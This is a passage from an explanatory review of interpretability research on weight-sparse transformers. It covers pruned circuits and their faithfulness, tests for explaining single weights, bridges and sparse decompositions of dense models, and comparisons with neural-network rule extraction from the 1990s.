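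A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware that does this performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the hardware that handles other operations. Calculations with weights scattered among zeros mostly can't run on the faster hardware. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

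They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an open problem.

### Circuits that do the task differently from the model

The pruning program looks for a small circuit that gives the right answers, which need not be how the model finds them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments on models trained on short stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but several tests suggested that the circuits misrepresented the models:

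- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for circuits that complete "when Leo ran, …" with "is" and the same sentence about Mia with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about ten.
- **A missing step.** In the full model, one attention head looks back at the name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head gives every token equal attention. The circuit works anyway because the values it kept are large only for names.
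- **Changed roles.** One node was negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another detected questions only after pruning.

A fourth test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut, but many of the pruned circuits were wrong on nearly all of these sentences. Repeating the pruning with different random starting values could give circuits that behaved in opposite ways.

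Part of the problem is that transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. After pruning switches off most nodes, this rescaling amplifies the few that remain. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but with them even the pronoun task required about 100 nodes.

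Drori concluded that the pruning method was flawed, but not necessarily the sparse training. One reader of the post suggested deleting different sets of nodes, including sets chosen to break the explanation. If the program always deletes everything outside the circuit, it can pick deletions whose effects cancel.

Gao and colleagues had accepted that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test, which replaces each irrelevant node's output with its output on a different text, was much harder for their circuits to pass. This again reflects the difference between accuracy and fidelity, since the pruning program selects circuits that give right answers.

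*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) avoided this by requiring each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers. The circuit for recognising one type of object then had about a third or a ninth as many weights as in the dense model. But pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's, which averaged about 11,000, or 15% of its 74,160 nodes.

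The sixteen-fold difference may partly reflect the fact that Gao and colleagues counted edges, since any circuit in a sparse model tends to have fewer edges per node. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so the counting method is probably not the whole explanation. Zhang's networks were trained with all their weights and pruned afterwards, whereas Gao and colleagues' models were trained with few nonzero weights. Pruning after training may therefore fail to simplify a computation that sparse training would have kept simple.

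### Explaining single weights

Each circuit explains one task, and a weight may do different things in different tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a given weight matters in any text, not just in one task.

For each weight, their program sets it to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A separate language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate conditions as short Python functions, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". The program then tests each condition in two ways, starting from a model without the weight:

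- **Recovery.** It restores the weight only where the condition holds and measures how much of the damage this repairs. A good condition repairs nearly all of it.
- **Inverse.** It restores the weight only where the condition does not hold. This should repair almost nothing.

Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight only on tokens where the condition holds lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight counts as explained if its best condition scores at least 0.75 and holds for at most half of all tokens. A condition that picks tokens at random would score at most about 0.5.

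They tested MLP weights from four models. The two sparse ones were one of Gao and colleagues' Python models and one of Drori's story models. The others were a dense version of Drori's model and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text as used to write the condition | New text | Reliable over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
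| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so about 20 of every 1,000 are not. The method explains two of those 20 and leaves 18 unexplained. In the dense model, it explains 15 of every 1,000 weights and leaves 985 unexplained. Sparse training removed most of the weights that a person can't understand, but it did not increase the number of understandable ones.

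The strictest test leaves at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models unexplained. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the conditions cannot express, since most conditions test a single token and few go beyond two or three neighbours. For one weight in the quote circuit, the best condition on a single token scored −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A condition that could check tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. The result depends on what the language of the explanations can express, as it did with M-of-N rules in the 1990s. The choice of language model to write the conditions also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

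Even a successful condition describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does in those cases. Conditions can still add detail to a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the conditions for its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Working from an existing dense model

Everything learned from a sparse model applies only to that model, which is Craven's objection to special training. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to answer it with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and placed a pair of translators before every layer to convert each model's values into the other's. Part of the training error measured how accurate the predictions remained when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

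In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that began with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to what it would be after a single quote, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and two edits to a four-layer model are weak evidence that the two models work alike throughout.

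Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense weights themselves. They replace a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ A · B,

which inserts a layer of intermediate units between the inputs and the outputs. Each unit reads a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. A unit with ten connections on each side has 20 edges but contributes to 100 entries of W, so a matrix full of non-zero weights can be close to a sum of sparse units. Setiono's hidden-unit splitting rested on a similar idea.

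The program chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text, using no more than a fixed number of non-zero weights. It can then rank the new units by their effect on a task, keep the top ones and fix the others at their average values.

Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix at a time in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. They compared the method with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using few active units. For the same loss in predictive quality, their method used less than 1% as much data and found circuits with fewer edges. Two exact decompositions into dense factors needed more edges, so the benefit came from sparsity, not just from adding intermediate units.

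Replacing a single matrix leaves the rest of the model as it was. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated, as they do when rules for one layer are substituted into the next. They had to retrain the non-zero values to get good predictions:

| Method | Training text (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition alone | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
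| Decomposition and retraining | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Training a sparse model from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

All three models had about 26.8 million non-zero weights. On two of the four tasks, the circuits from the model trained from scratch and the decomposed model were similar in size. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the model trained from scratch hurt performance little or even improved it. Deleting the decomposed model's circuit hurt performance on all four tasks.

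The method saves data for anyone who already has a dense model, but the figures leave out the text that GPT-2 was trained on. Only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The new model was retrained to predict text well, not to imitate GPT-2, so its loss of 3.44 doesn't show that it makes the same predictions as GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also warn against treating each unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

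Other researchers have made only part of a model sparse or left it unchanged. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a trained model's attention sparse without worsening its predictions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for small circuits among the neurons of ordinary models. If such circuits prove faithful to how the models compute, there is less reason to train a special sparse network.

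### Old methods and new ones

Gao and colleagues share a strategy with Ishikawa, Blasig and Setiono, which is to train a network so that few weights remain and then read those. They use it for a different purpose:

| | Sparse-weight methods of the 1990s | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| How weights reach zero | A penalty, or deletion and retraining | A fixed number survives each training step |
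| Why few weights help | Fewer candidate rules for each unit | Fewer connections to trace from each node |
| Result | If-then rules for the whole network | A diagram of the part that does one task |
| Usual check | Accuracy on known or new cases | Switching off the circuit, or everything else |
| Non-zero weights | Tens to hundreds | Up to tens of millions |

There was some precedent for checking an explanation by intervening in the network, since MofN had set groups of inputs to zero to test whether a unit would switch. But the older researchers mostly judged the finished rules by their predictions, whereas a circuit is also a claim about which parts of the network produce its output. Because the circuit consisted of particular nodes, Drori could compare their behaviour before and after pruning.

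A circuit also covers much less than a rule list. NeuroRule's rules gave a class for every customer in the database, while each of the 20 circuits covers one narrow choice in Python code. OpenAI says large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

Some of the old difficulties with hidden units have returned. Unit-by-unit extraction needed units that were clearly on or off, so Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could be limited to two values. Often it could, but the results were noisy, and among models of the same size, those with fewer non-zero weights generally did worse. González and colleagues had found the same conflict in much smaller networks. Some nodes that failed the test were still understandable. One in the bracket circuit has three levels, for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list, much like the clusters in NeuroRule.

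The activity of the units may also need its own constraint, as in Ishikawa's method. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense but allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active in new text. Its predictions were right in 87% of cases, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right in 50%. The models tested were also small, with five layers, and had learned only from children's stories.

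Gao and colleagues report that in the harder tasks, concepts are still distributed over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Circuits, like rule lists, grow with the complexity of the behaviour they describe. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, perhaps too large to interpret without automated help. They also think such models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what Thrun concluded about much smaller networks.
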